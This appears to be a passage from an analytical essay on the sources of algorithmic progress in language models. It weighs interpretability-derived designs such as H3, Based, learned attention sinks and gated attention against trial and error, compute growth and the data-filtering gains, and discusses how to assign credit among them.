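Filtering may also help less as compute grows. In the study that matched data to benchmarks, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the trend pointed to the top 30% at 10²³. Matching still saved between 1.8× and 2.8× in compute across the tested range of 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, go further and argue that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained networks of different sizes on the original text and each filtered version, often repeating the text many times. In the smallest network, with 15 million weights, the unfiltered text never gave as low a loss as four of the five filtered versions. In a network with a billion weights,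 it gave the lowest loss of all. Larger networks even benefited when the researchers added pages with the words in random order.

One reason is that a strict filter leaves little text, so a long training run has to repeat it. Mohri and colleagues also suggest that a large network can process bad text separately from good text, while a small one lacks the capacity. They prove a version of this for a simple linear network, but present it as an explanation after the fact.

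One study used experiments with up to 10 billion tokens of text to predict that the whole of a 240-trillion-token crawl would overtake one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is roughly 2,000 times the study's figure for the largest current training runs, so filtering should remain useful for some time. The prediction is also a very long extrapolation. But if the gain from filtering shrinks with compute while the gain from the Transformer grows, small experiments overstate how much better data matters in the largest models. Forethought cites the result as evidence that some improvements that seem independent of scale may help little at the frontier. Automated tests that use little compute would have the same weakness, because they would favor filters that are too strict for a large model.

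### The quality of data and its use

Gundlach objects that much of the apparent gain comes from using data better. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, compared with an estimated 100 billion for the original. But OpenAI had probably repeated a small dataset about ten times and trained a network of the wrong size for it. With a larger dataset and no repetition, OpenAI might have saved much of the compute without better text. Gundlach guesses that data quality alone was worth 2× to 4× over the period.

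This objection is weaker against Patel and Han's 12×. At 20 tokens per weight, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a network of about 290 million weights on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens, so even the oldest dataset was large enough to avoid repetition, and Patel and Han had adjusted the network size for each dataset. Most of their gain must come from what the text contains. Gundlach's other reservation, that FineWeb-Edu may be closer to what HellaSwag tests without being better text in general, applies to both comparisons.

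## Designs that came from looking inside trained networks

A developer can choose data by benchmark score without knowing how a network produces its answers. Interpretability research tries to explain that process, for example by finding which attention heads copy names from earlier in a text. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a 2026 position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, applies the term to any work that aims to explain or analyze an AI model. It calls such work actionable if it leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

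Inspection, broadly defined, also includes analyzing gradients, which led to the LSTM, and comparing training errors, which led to residual networks. Interpretability, in the narrower sense of explaining what the parts of a trained network do, accounts for almost none of the measured gains up to 2023. The Transformer came from reasoning about long sentences and parallel chips, and the ratio of training data to parameters came from comparing final losses. The designs most likely to owe something to interpretability are those that followed the discovery of induction heads, which copy earlier patterns, and of attention sinks, where heads put much of their attention on the first token.

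### Induction heads and the recall tests

If a story mentions "Ms Okafor" and "Ms" appears again later, an induction head finds the token that followed the first "Ms" and makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. This takes two attention heads in successive layers. The earlier head stores in each token a copy of the token before it. The induction head then finds a token whose stored copy matches the current token, and copies the token it finds.

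*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), from Anthropic, presented evidence that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from its input without any change to its weights. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this for small models. Researchers switched off all the induction heads in three models that were learning invented token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and one with 3 billion got much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

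Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used these findings to improve state space models, recurrent networks whose main step is linear:

x_i = A·x_{i−1} + B·u_i

y_i = C·x_i + D·u_i

Here u_i is the input at step i, x_i the state, y_i the output, and A, B, C and D are tables of weights. The amount of computation in such a model grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, while in attention it grows with the square of the length. But state space models were worse than Transformers at predicting language.

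To find out why, the group tested small networks on two tasks. In the induction task, the network had to output the token that had followed a special marker. In associative recall, it was given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and then had to output the number paired with one of the letters. The table also shows perplexity on web text for larger networks of about 125 million weights.

| Layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity (lower is better) |
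|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3, the new design | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models could not reliably remember what followed an event or compare tokens across a sequence. Their new layer, H3, computes

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where Q, K and V are queries, keys and values as in attention. The shift step delays each key by one token, so that multiplying by V links a value to the key before it. The diagonal step stores the result, and multiplying by Q retrieves it when the same key comes up again. An induction head works in much the same way.

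H3's designers credit the induction-head research for their choice of tests, though their associative recall task goes back to a 2016 paper. They credit linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less computation, for the form of the layer. H3 clearly came from insight, but interpretability research identified the problem and supplied only part of the solution.

The group's best result came from a hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest. Its perplexity was 19.6, one point better than the Transformer's. Gated State Spaces had done badly on both tasks, yet a hybrid that used it in place of H3 reached 19.8. Most of the H3 hybrid's advantage therefore came from mixing attention with another type of layer, a benefit the recall tests gave no reason to expect.

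### What happened to H3 and Based

A year later, a group that included two of H3's designers trained 17 models on the same text and compared H3 with a stronger Transformer (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023, *Zoology*). H3 did worse, with a perplexity of 12.06 against the Transformer's 11.01, even though it had a third more weights and used slightly more compute.

They traced most of the gap to recall, the ability that H3's designers had tried to add. On average, 82% of the difference between attention and H3-like designs came from 6.4% of the tokens. These tokens complete a word pair that has already appeared in the passage but is uncommon in the training data. A Transformer with 70 million weights predicted them better than Hyena, a successor to H3, did with 1.4 billion.

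The earlier tests were too easy because they had only one question per sequence, always at the same position, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens, while ordinary text requires many recalls at varying distances. The group designed a harder test, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), and used it to develop the Based architecture. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) describes this architecture, which combines linear attention over the whole text with exact attention over a short window of recent tokens.

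| Model with about 1.3 billion weights | Perplexity | Extracting facts from documents | Tokens generated per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 73% | 1.0 |
| Based | 7.43 | 24% | 24.3 |
| Mamba, a rival state space model | 7.48 | 13% | 25.7 |

Based therefore generates text far faster than a Transformer, but its loss is slightly higher after the same amount of training data. The results show no saving in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The group also proved that a recurrent model needs a state that grows with the length of the sequence to solve MQAR, so no recurrent model with a fixed-size state can match attention's recall on arbitrarily long texts. This is a more precise version of the bottleneck that Bahdanau and colleagues suspected in 2014.

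The largest H3 hybrid had 2.7 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model about a thousand times as large, with 2.8 trillion weights. As Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe, 69 of its 93 layers replace ordinary attention with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size state. But these layers descend from neither H3 nor Based. According to *SWGDN* (2026), they extend an earlier design called Gated DeltaNet, whose state S changes by the rule

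S_t = S̄_t + β_t·(v_t − S̄_t·k_t)·k_tᵀ

where S̄_t is the old state after some decay. The layer looks up what the state holds for the key k_t, compares it with the new value v_t, and corrects part of the difference. The number β_t sets how much.

The recall research influenced Kimi K3 more indirectly. Moonshot's researchers used MQAR as one of their small-scale tests when they developed Kimi Delta Attention in 2025. The layer contains short convolutions, which resemble H3's shift step. But Primer's automated search had found a similar convolution in 2021, so the resemblance doesn't show where the idea came from.

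Orgad and colleagues claim a stronger link to Mamba, saying that induction heads directly influenced its design. Mamba's inventors did use an induction task to motivate the model, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models contain layers from its successor, Mamba-2. If the claim is right, a design influenced by this research is in use at large scale. However, Mamba's main change was to let the input control what the state keeps, and LSTM gates had done that since the 1990s.

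### Attention sinks and learned sinks

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. In most trained Transformers, much of it goes to the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reported this pattern in work on running models on endless text. Dropping the oldest tokens to save memory made the models' predictions collapse, but keeping the first four tokens restored them.

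They then trained two networks with 160 million weights, one with a special token at the start of every sample to serve as the sink. The training losses followed nearly the same curve. The network with the special token could process long streams by keeping only that token as a sink, while the other needed several. This finding clearly led to the design, but the design helped in running the model, not in training it.

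OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 have a learned sink inside the softmax. Each head's weight on token j is

exp(s_j)/(exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_k))

where the s's are attention scores and b is a number the head learns. If every score is far below b, the weights add up to almost nothing and the head has almost no output. OpenAI likened this to attention sinks and cited the 2023 work. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion weights, so a finding about trained networks had reached a leading open model. OpenAI did not publish an ablation, so nobody outside the company knows how much compute the change saves, if any.

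### Gated attention

A gate can also let a head do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, multiplied the output Y of each head by numbers between 0 and 1:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X·W)

where X is the layer's input, W a table of weights and σ the logistic function. They compared more than 30 variants. The table shows some of the results for mixture-of-experts networks with 15 billion weights. The last column is the fraction of the best gate's improvement in perplexity.

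| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity | Part of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 0% |
| Separate gate for each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 100% |
| Same gate for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 85% |
| Gate on the values | 29.7% | 5.820 | 78% |
| Output gate that cannot fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 48% |

The gate in the last row leaves the sink almost intact but still gives about half the improvement, so removing the sink is unlikely to be the main reason gating lowers the loss. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain to an added nonlinearity and to the gate's ability to shut off irrelevant output.

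By their account, they found the gate through an ablation followed by guided trial, so it did not come from the study of sinks either. They had been examining Switch Heads, a design in which a gate chooses between several versions of an attention head, and found that much of the benefit remained with only one version to choose from. They then tried gates in five positions. After seeing that the best gates were mostly close to zero, they hypothesized that gating would reduce sinks, and checked whether it did.

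Bondarenko and colleagues had also gone from a finding to a design two years earlier, in 2023. They noticed that some attention heads were in effect learning to do nothing, which produced extreme values inside the network. Such values make it hard to store a model's numbers at low precision, so the group added a gate to remove them. Qiu and colleagues call this the most closely related work, but don't say it gave them the idea.

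Their runs allow a rough estimate of the compute saved. In a dense network with 1.7 billion weights trained on 400 billion tokens, gating lowered the perplexity from 7.499 to 7.404. Training the ungated network on 3.5 trillion tokens instead lowered it to 6.180. If the loss falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of training tokens between those two points, gating lowers it as much as training on about 1.15× as many tokens. Applying the same slope to the 15-billion-weight networks gives about 1.7×, although that slope comes from a different kind of network. Added to the MIT total for 2023, these gains would have log shares of about 2% and 6%.

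Gating may matter more for long texts. The gated and ungated 1.7-billion-weight models were nearly equal at up to 32,000 tokens before the researchers extended them to 128,000. Afterward, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-context benchmark and the ungated one 31.7.

Gated attention has spread quickly. Alibaba used it in Qwen3-Next in 2025, and Kimi K3 has it in all 24 layers that still use full attention. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, the October 2026 successor, reuses K3's pretrained base. Moonshot puts K3's overall scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, according to hfviewer (2026), but has not said how much of the gain comes from the gates. Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the published effect of gating on sinks, but their models had only about a million weights, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

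### The dispute over the record

Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, wrote in 2019 that ordinary trial and error and automated architecture search were far ahead of designing models from principles. The best success he could name for principled design was a 2016 study that explained the checkerboard patterns in machine-generated images and showed how to avoid them. He noted that it had helped models do what people intended more than it had raised benchmark scores. Orgad and colleagues also say that architectures improve largely through trial and error, so his view of it still holds. Automated architecture search has turned out weaker than he expected, although AI agents are now making trials much easier to run.

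In a 2023 discussion, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, asked for one substantial state-of-the-art advance that research into the workings of trained networks had decisively influenced. Someone offered Hyena, which later did worse than attention in the tests by Arora and colleagues. A better answer would have been Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus's 2013 work. They visualized what AlexNet's filters responded to, saw flaws in the early layers and changed those layers, which produced a more accurate ImageNet classifier. No language model advance has yet met Hendrycks's request. Gated attention has a measured gain, but it came mainly from trials. The learned sinks in gpt-oss did come from a finding about trained networks, but no published result shows a gain from them.

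Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, said in September 2023 that he knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had contributed to state-of-the-art models or lasted as models grew. He was discussing H3, and he was right about it. His broader claim was reasonable at the time, but gpt-oss is a later counterexample, at least among open models. The evidence still supports the weaker claim that interpretability has contributed little to the measured savings in training compute.

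In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Potts, who works at Stanford, argued that there were already "many clear cases" of improvement. Potts names H3, Based, the work by Zeiler and Fergus, and register tokens, which are extra tokens that researchers added to image Transformers after finding that the networks were using patches of background as storage. Meta's DINOv3, an image model with 7 billion weights, uses register tokens. The influence is clear in these cases, but a large gain is harder to show, and the leading open models did not adopt H3 or Based.

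Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Potts says that all major innovations derive from interpretability, in which he includes informal analysis of how networks learn and behave. He gives better position encodings as an example in his answer to Sutton's bitter lesson, the view that general methods with more compute beat designs built on human knowledge. However, rotary encoding came from a mathematical requirement that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, so it came from insight but not from interpretability in the narrow sense. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 study of how other researchers use interpretability papers, which found that most citations do not credit the papers with any change to training, architecture or evaluation.

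### What a small share implies for publishing

Some AI safety researchers worry that published interpretability work helps companies build more capable AI sooner, before anyone knows how to make it safe. H3 became a test case in 2023 because its designers had openly used Anthropic's findings. A common reply is that progress rarely comes from understanding, so publishing such work should speed up AI very little.

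This reply is somewhat persuasive about the past. If interpretability had supplied 2% of a year's algorithmic progress, measured on a log scale, the same progress would have taken about a week longer without it. The delay would have been even shorter if trial and error had soon produced the same designs, as it did with gated attention.

The reply is much weaker as a prediction. The past share reflects tools that could explain only small parts of small networks, and Orgad and colleagues say the field is still at an early stage. Better tools might find faults that nobody can find today. Most of the gains in the MIT total came from the Transformer alone, so a long run of small contributions doesn't rule out a large one. Chan made a similar point when he cautioned against concluding that everything should be published. Few advances last, so each case provides little information, but a single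 important one could have a very large effect.

Because the tools are immature, the evidence for their benefits is also limited. Potts, who is optimistic about the field, wrote in 2025 that he could not yet point to a success story in AI safety. Anyone who discounts early failures when judging whether interpretability will make AI safer should also discount them when judging whether it will make AI more capable. An experiment would be more informative than the share of past progress that came from looking inside trained networks. Researchers could have two groups of AI agents design architectures with the same compute, give only one group interpretability tools, and compare the best designs at several scales.

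## How the shares change with the rule for assigning credit

Nobody has run such an experiment, so any estimate of the split between understanding and trial and error has to come from the histories of individual innovations. Most of these innovations needed both an idea and a lot of testing. The share of the measured gain in language models that is credited to insight can be anything from zero to about 99%, depending on how one divides the credit.

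### The cases side by side

The table gives log shares of the 3,360× total for 2023. "If added" marks an innovation outside that total, which would have roughly the share shown if its gain multiplied with the others.

| Innovation | Log share | What prompted it | What settled it | When an explanation arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0%, as the reference | Analysis of vanishing gradients | Artificial tasks with long delays | Six years before publication |
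| Residual connections | Part of the Transformer's 72% | Deeper networks that trained worse | Months of trials, then ImageNet | Three months later |
| Transformer | 72% | Limits of recurrent networks | Months of testing variants | In advance for attention; still missing for the growing advantage |
| Ratio of data to model size | 16% | A formula fitted to over 400 runs | One large run, Chinchilla | Two years later |
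| Mixture of experts | 9% | The aim of adding weights without adding FLOPs per token | Comparisons with dense models | Effect of scale still disputed |
| Pre-normalization | 1.7% | Derivation for residual networks | Comparison of several arrangements | 2016 for residual networks, 2020 for Transformers |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.0% | A mathematical requirement | Training runs | In advance |
| SwiGLU | 0.4% | Success of gates in other networks | Comparison of several functions | Still disputed |
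| Primer's changes | 8% if added | Random edits to a program | Automated scoring | Partly, afterward |
| Muon | 1% to 8% if added | A derivation | A speed contest | Partly, in advance |
| Gated attention | 2% to 6% if added | An ablation of another design | Comparison of over 30 variants | Partly, afterward |
| Filtering of training text | Up to 12% if added | Guesses about which text is useful | Hundreds of test runs | About five years later, for classifiers |
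| muP | Not measured | Theory of very wide networks | A 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 | In advance |

The shares for the small changes use the method from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which shrinks the separate gains in proportion to their logarithms until together they equal the combined gain of 1.33×.

All of these innovations had to work in experiments, and all but Primer's changes began with some reason or observation. They differ in how much of the innovation that reason determined. The analysis behind the LSTM determined the formula for its cell, and the theory behind muP determined how each learning rate should change with width. The arguments for the Transformer gave a direction but left most of its design undecided. Shazeer had only a hint about where to look when he developed SwiGLU.

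The innovations with the most complete theory have the smallest measured shares, partly because of how gains are measured. The LSTM is the baseline, and muP mostly saves compute in tuning, which compute-equivalent gain doesn't count. As a result, the estimate of the insight-driven share depends mostly on innovations whose theory was incomplete.

### Three rules for assigning credit

One rule gives all the credit to the source of the idea. The Transformer, the data ratio, pre-normalization and rotary encoding then count as insight-driven, and their combined share is 91%. Mixture-of-experts designs also had a clear rationale, and including them raises the share to about 99%. If a fitted formula without an explanation doesn't count as insight, the data ratio drops out and the range becomes 75% to 83%. This rule favors understanding, because people rarely try something for no reason, and it leaves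 out well-reasoned ideas that failed.

Another rule gives the credit to the experiment that established the innovation. Applied strictly, it reduces the insight-driven share to zero, since no developer adopts a design without testing it. A milder version credits insight if the experiment tested a prediction rather than chose among variants. Chinchilla and the first runs with rotary encoding both tested predictions, so the insight-driven share is 17%. If the 400 runs behind Chinchilla's prediction count as a search, the share falls to 1%.

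A third rule credits an idea with the progress that would have been delayed without it. For the 2023 total, that credit may be zero, because if someone had stumbled on the Transformer in 2021, developers could still have been using it by 2023. A fairer measure adds up the benefit over the whole period. In the MIT fits, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew from 77× in 2017 to about 1,440× in 2023, and its natural logarithm rose in nearly a straight line from 4.3 to 7.3. The area under that line is about 34.8. A two-year delay would have removed the first 9.7, or 28%, so the idea would get credit for 28% of the Transformer's 72% share, which is 20 percentage points.

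| Delay without the idea | Part of the Transformer's benefit lost, 2017–2023 | Credit to insight, in points of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | 10 |
| 2 years | 28% | 20 |
| 4 years | 61% | 44 |
| 6 years or more | 100% | 72 |

The data ratio, pre-normalization and rotary encoding could together add as many as 19 more points. The data ratio should probably get few of its 16. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that researchers found the error in the data ratio soon after training runs grew large enough for it to matter. If so, they would probably have noticed it soon anyway.

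Nobody knows how long the Transformer would have been delayed. By 2017 attention was already standard in translation, and several groups were trying to get rid of sequential computation, which suggests a delay of a year or two. But Uszkoreit's colleagues had doubts, which suggests a longer delay. Forethought argues that the Transformer could not have gone unnoticed for long, because its advantage grows with compute. Even a badly built one in 2026 might be 100× better than an LSTM, instead of 1,000×.

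The same test applies to trial and error. If another team would have got the design working a year later, the months of tuning at Google get 10 points. Assuming a two-year delay for the idea, the remaining 42 of the Transformer's 72 points go to whatever made the discovery likely around that time, such as fast parallel chips and a growing number of researchers.

| Rule | Insight-driven share |
|---|---|
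| Source of the idea | 75% to 99% |
| Experiment that established it, strict version | 0% |
| Experiment that established it, unless it tested a prediction | 1% to 17% |
| Delay of two years without the idea for the Transformer | 20% to 39% |
| Delay of four years without the idea for the Transformer | 44% to 63% |

Reclassifying the Transformer moves 72 percentage points of credit between understanding and trial and error, while reclassifying all the other innovations together can move at most 28, so whichever side gets the Transformer has the majority. This remains true under the other assumptions considered so far, such as a larger gain from mixture-of-experts models, because the Transformer's share stays between 56% and 78%.

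That would not be true under a competing estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses its fitted formula to predict the loss of a Transformer and of another architecture with the same size and data, then calculates how much extra compute would close the gap. Its median estimate is 7.2× (95% confidence interval 3.3× to 45.7×), which is only about 20% of the paper's total on a log scale. The MIT study cites the same paper for a gain of 60×, which is outside that interval, and the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

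The 7.2× may be too low, because the fit would probably count any growth in the Transformer's advantage as general yearly progress. But if 20% is right, about four fifths of the total came from other sources. Most of those lack a measured gain or a known history, so they can't be classified under any rule.

### Growth in compute as a third claimant

Much of the measured gain exists only because training runs became larger. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the MIT group estimates that algorithms improved by only about 20×, less than the 32× it expects from ten years of hardware improvement. On a log scale, that 20× gain is 37% of the full 3,360× gain. The other 63% appears only as training runs grow from 10¹⁶ FLOP to the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of notable models in 2023.

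One could credit that part to growth in compute, whose share depends on the starting point. If one starts from the compute of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, later growth accounts for about 40% of the Transformer's log gain, or 29 points of the total, and nearly all of the data ratio's 16 points. Compute then gets about 45% of the credit, and the Transformer as it was in 2017 gets 43%. Insight keeps 46% to 54% of the total under the rule that credits the source of the idea, and nothing under the strict rule that credits experiments. Whether insight or trial and error gets the larger share still depends on the Transformer.

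This third share arguably counts compute twice. Analysts already credit larger training runs with the extra FLOPs, and compute-equivalent gain is meant to measure what algorithms add beyond that. More compute would also have improved an LSTM much less. The extra gain needed both the Transformer and the larger runs, so it can't be divided between them by arithmetic alone. The same is true of the Transformer itself, which needed both an idea and months of tuning.

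### Explanations that put compute and infrastructure first

Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that improve with more computation win in the long run. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but simpler methods overtook those programs as computers became cheaper. The Transformer fits this pattern well, because it dropped the assumption that a network should read text in order, and its advantage has grown with compute.

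However, Sutton's argument is about which methods win, not whether people find them through insight or search. Someone who works out in advance which methods will benefit from more compute has understood something important, as Uszkoreit and Shazeer did when they noticed that recurrence wasted the capacity of parallel chips.

Andrej Karpathy has argued that computing infrastructure and software limited the pace of deep learning for decades. His example is AlexNet. Yann LeCun, who trained networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, would have recognized nearly everything about its architecture and training. The main changes since then were faster chips, larger hard drives, software for programming graphics chips, and the online services that researchers used to collect and label the images in ImageNet. Karpathy therefore gives most of the credit for AlexNet to the thousands of engineers behind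 these improvements, and sees no single moment of discovery.

This is a strong argument under the delay rule. It is hard to think of an insight that would have produced AlexNet ten years earlier, but if graphics chips had arrived a few years later, AlexNet probably would have too. Infrastructure also explains the 42 points credited above to neither the idea nor the tuning. But it explains when a breakthrough became possible better than which design it would be. Everyone at Google had access to the same chips in 2016, and most of them kept working on recurrent networks.

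Forethought's position is that more compute can make some improvements easier to discover. When an improvement's gain grows with scale, a bigger experiment makes it stand out more clearly from a well-tuned baseline, so researchers need less judgment to recognize it. A bigger experiment doesn't make an improvement easier to find if it saves the same factor at every scale. Larger training runs may also open up improvements that were worthless at smaller sizes. The MIT group similarly argues that limits on compute would make such improvements harder to discover as well as less valuable.

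If Forethought is right, compute partly replaces understanding. A theory might have let a researcher predict from small runs that the Transformer's lead would grow, but a researcher with enough compute could have observed it directly. Still, a large run shows the value only of designs that someone has thought to try. Both points apply to the data ratio, where the error became easy to see at scale, but correcting it took a careful analysis of hundreds of smaller runs.

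### How much was left to find after each new idea

Byrnes describes two schools of thought about the pace of improvement. One, which he loosely associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, holds that people quickly get close to the highest efficiency possible with their data and hardware, except when they change paradigm and start doing something different. The other holds that many improvements always remain, which take thousands of person-years to find and together increase efficiency by orders of magnitude.

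If the first school is right, trial and error within a paradigm runs out of large gains early, so most progress depends on whoever starts the next one. If the second is right, the long series of small improvements matters most, and patient testing can find many of those improvements without much theory.

Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports the first school. Excluding the Transformer and the data ratio, he estimates that changes to the learning algorithm saved less than 10× between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. He adds that gains from optimizing for particular hardware are limited, because a chip can't be used at more than 100% of its capacity. He doesn't regard the analogy as strong evidence, and he had not checked whether the same holds for image recognition.

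The evidence on data is better for the second school. Patel and Han's 12× gain came largely from several years of changes to which web pages models are trained on, and those changes were made mostly by testing. The NanoGPT speedrun is more ambiguous. Most of its 31× speedup in under two years came from adopting existing research, although it looks like a long series of small improvements. The later inventions added much less.

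In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and a former chief scientist of OpenAI, divided the field's history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He predicted a new age of research from 2026. He expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what AI can do.

The measured gains fit Sutskever's first two periods fairly well. Residual connections and the Transformer date from the age of research. The largest gain of the following period came from working out how to scale the Transformer correctly, and much of the rest came from an old idea becoming more valuable. His prediction is harder to judge. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have recently contributed more than compute at Anthropic is consistent with it, but Anthropic hasn't published what the new algorithms are. Sutskever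 also has an interest in being right, because he founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that is betting on research. His sense of "research" includes trial and error, so progress in a new age of research would not necessarily come from understanding.

Many theorists expect deep learning to become a science in which researchers can predict results before running an experiment. Their best evidence is that some predictions already work. muP predicts how learning rates should change with width, and Cagnetta and colleagues predicted a scaling exponent from the statistics of text without fitting it to any training runs. In engineering, theory has sometimes arrived late and then become useful. Steam engines were in use for more than a century before thermodynamics explained their limits, and Rudolf Diesel later used thermodynamics to plan a more efficient engine. Theory could therefore account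 for a large share of future progress even if its past share was small. However, SELU and Fixup also had careful mathematics behind them and lost to ordinary networks, so correct predictions about a simplified network don't guarantee a useful design.

### What companies spend on experiments

Histories of successful innovations leave out most of the work, so it helps to look at how companies spend their money. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares total spending on research and development with the estimated cost of the training runs that produced released models. The last column of the table follows from its figures.

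| Company and period | Compute spending on R&D | Part spent on final runs | Other spending per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their IPO prospectuses. The OpenAI figure is less solid because Epoch AI based it on press reports about investor documents, which partly relied on projections. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure. Without the doubling, final runs would account for about 12%, so the conclusion would hardly change.

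MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on those models.

Anthropic seems to have similar priorities. According to its IPO filing, it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). These figures don't show how much of the research spending went to final runs.

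These figures make it very unlikely that companies design models mainly on paper, but they don't show that companies work mainly by trial and error. The other spending includes generating synthetic data and training models that companies never release, as well as experiments. The figures are also in money rather than FLOPs, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Above all, testing a precise theory costs as much as testing a guess. Particle physicists, for example, have theories and still spend billions on experiments.

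Comparing leaders with followers might be more informative. A company that can learn from its rivals which ideas work should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Even a clear pattern would only show that results are easy to copy, whether they came from a theory or a lucky setting.

### Whether researchers' thinking can replace experiments

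Economists have studied a closely related question, how easily AI companies can replace compute for experiments with more work by researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe effective research effort as

F = (γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is research compute, L is researchers' labor and γ is the weight of compute. The number σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, either input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input holds back progress, and at 0 extra labor is useless without more compute.

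When σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ). Tadepalli uses a model of this kind by Ryan Greenblatt, with exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. With those weights, a company that gets ten times as much labor but no more compute increases its research effort 3.5-fold if σ is 1, about 5-fold if σ is 2.58, and not at all if σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During that time compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. Their main estimate, based on how strongly the companies shifted from labor to compute in response, is σ = 2.58, which means that the two are good substitutes. Their alternative model replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the estimate of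 σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is worthless without more large experiments.

The two results are very far apart, and the data don't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute for every company in every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it holds the number of large experiments constant. The spending figures above also cast doubt on the assumption. Whitfill and Wu counted the compute used to train known models, and OpenAI's other research spending in 2024 was about nine times the cost of its final runs, not a third of it. The error would be harmless if it were the same every year, but there is no evidence that it was.

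Even a reliable estimate of σ would be only weak evidence about understanding, because labor in these models includes writing code, fixing bugs and monitoring runs as well as thinking about why networks behave as they do. A high value would show that people can save compute somehow, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If the value were low, it would show that ideas need large tests, but this is also true of ideas derived from a good theory.

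In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list the data they would most like AI companies to publish, including how fast algorithms are improving inside each company, how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and running models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would narrow the range for σ and show how much experimenting went into each gain. To separate insight from search, companies would also have to record, before trying each change, why they expected it to work, and keep the records of the changes that failed.
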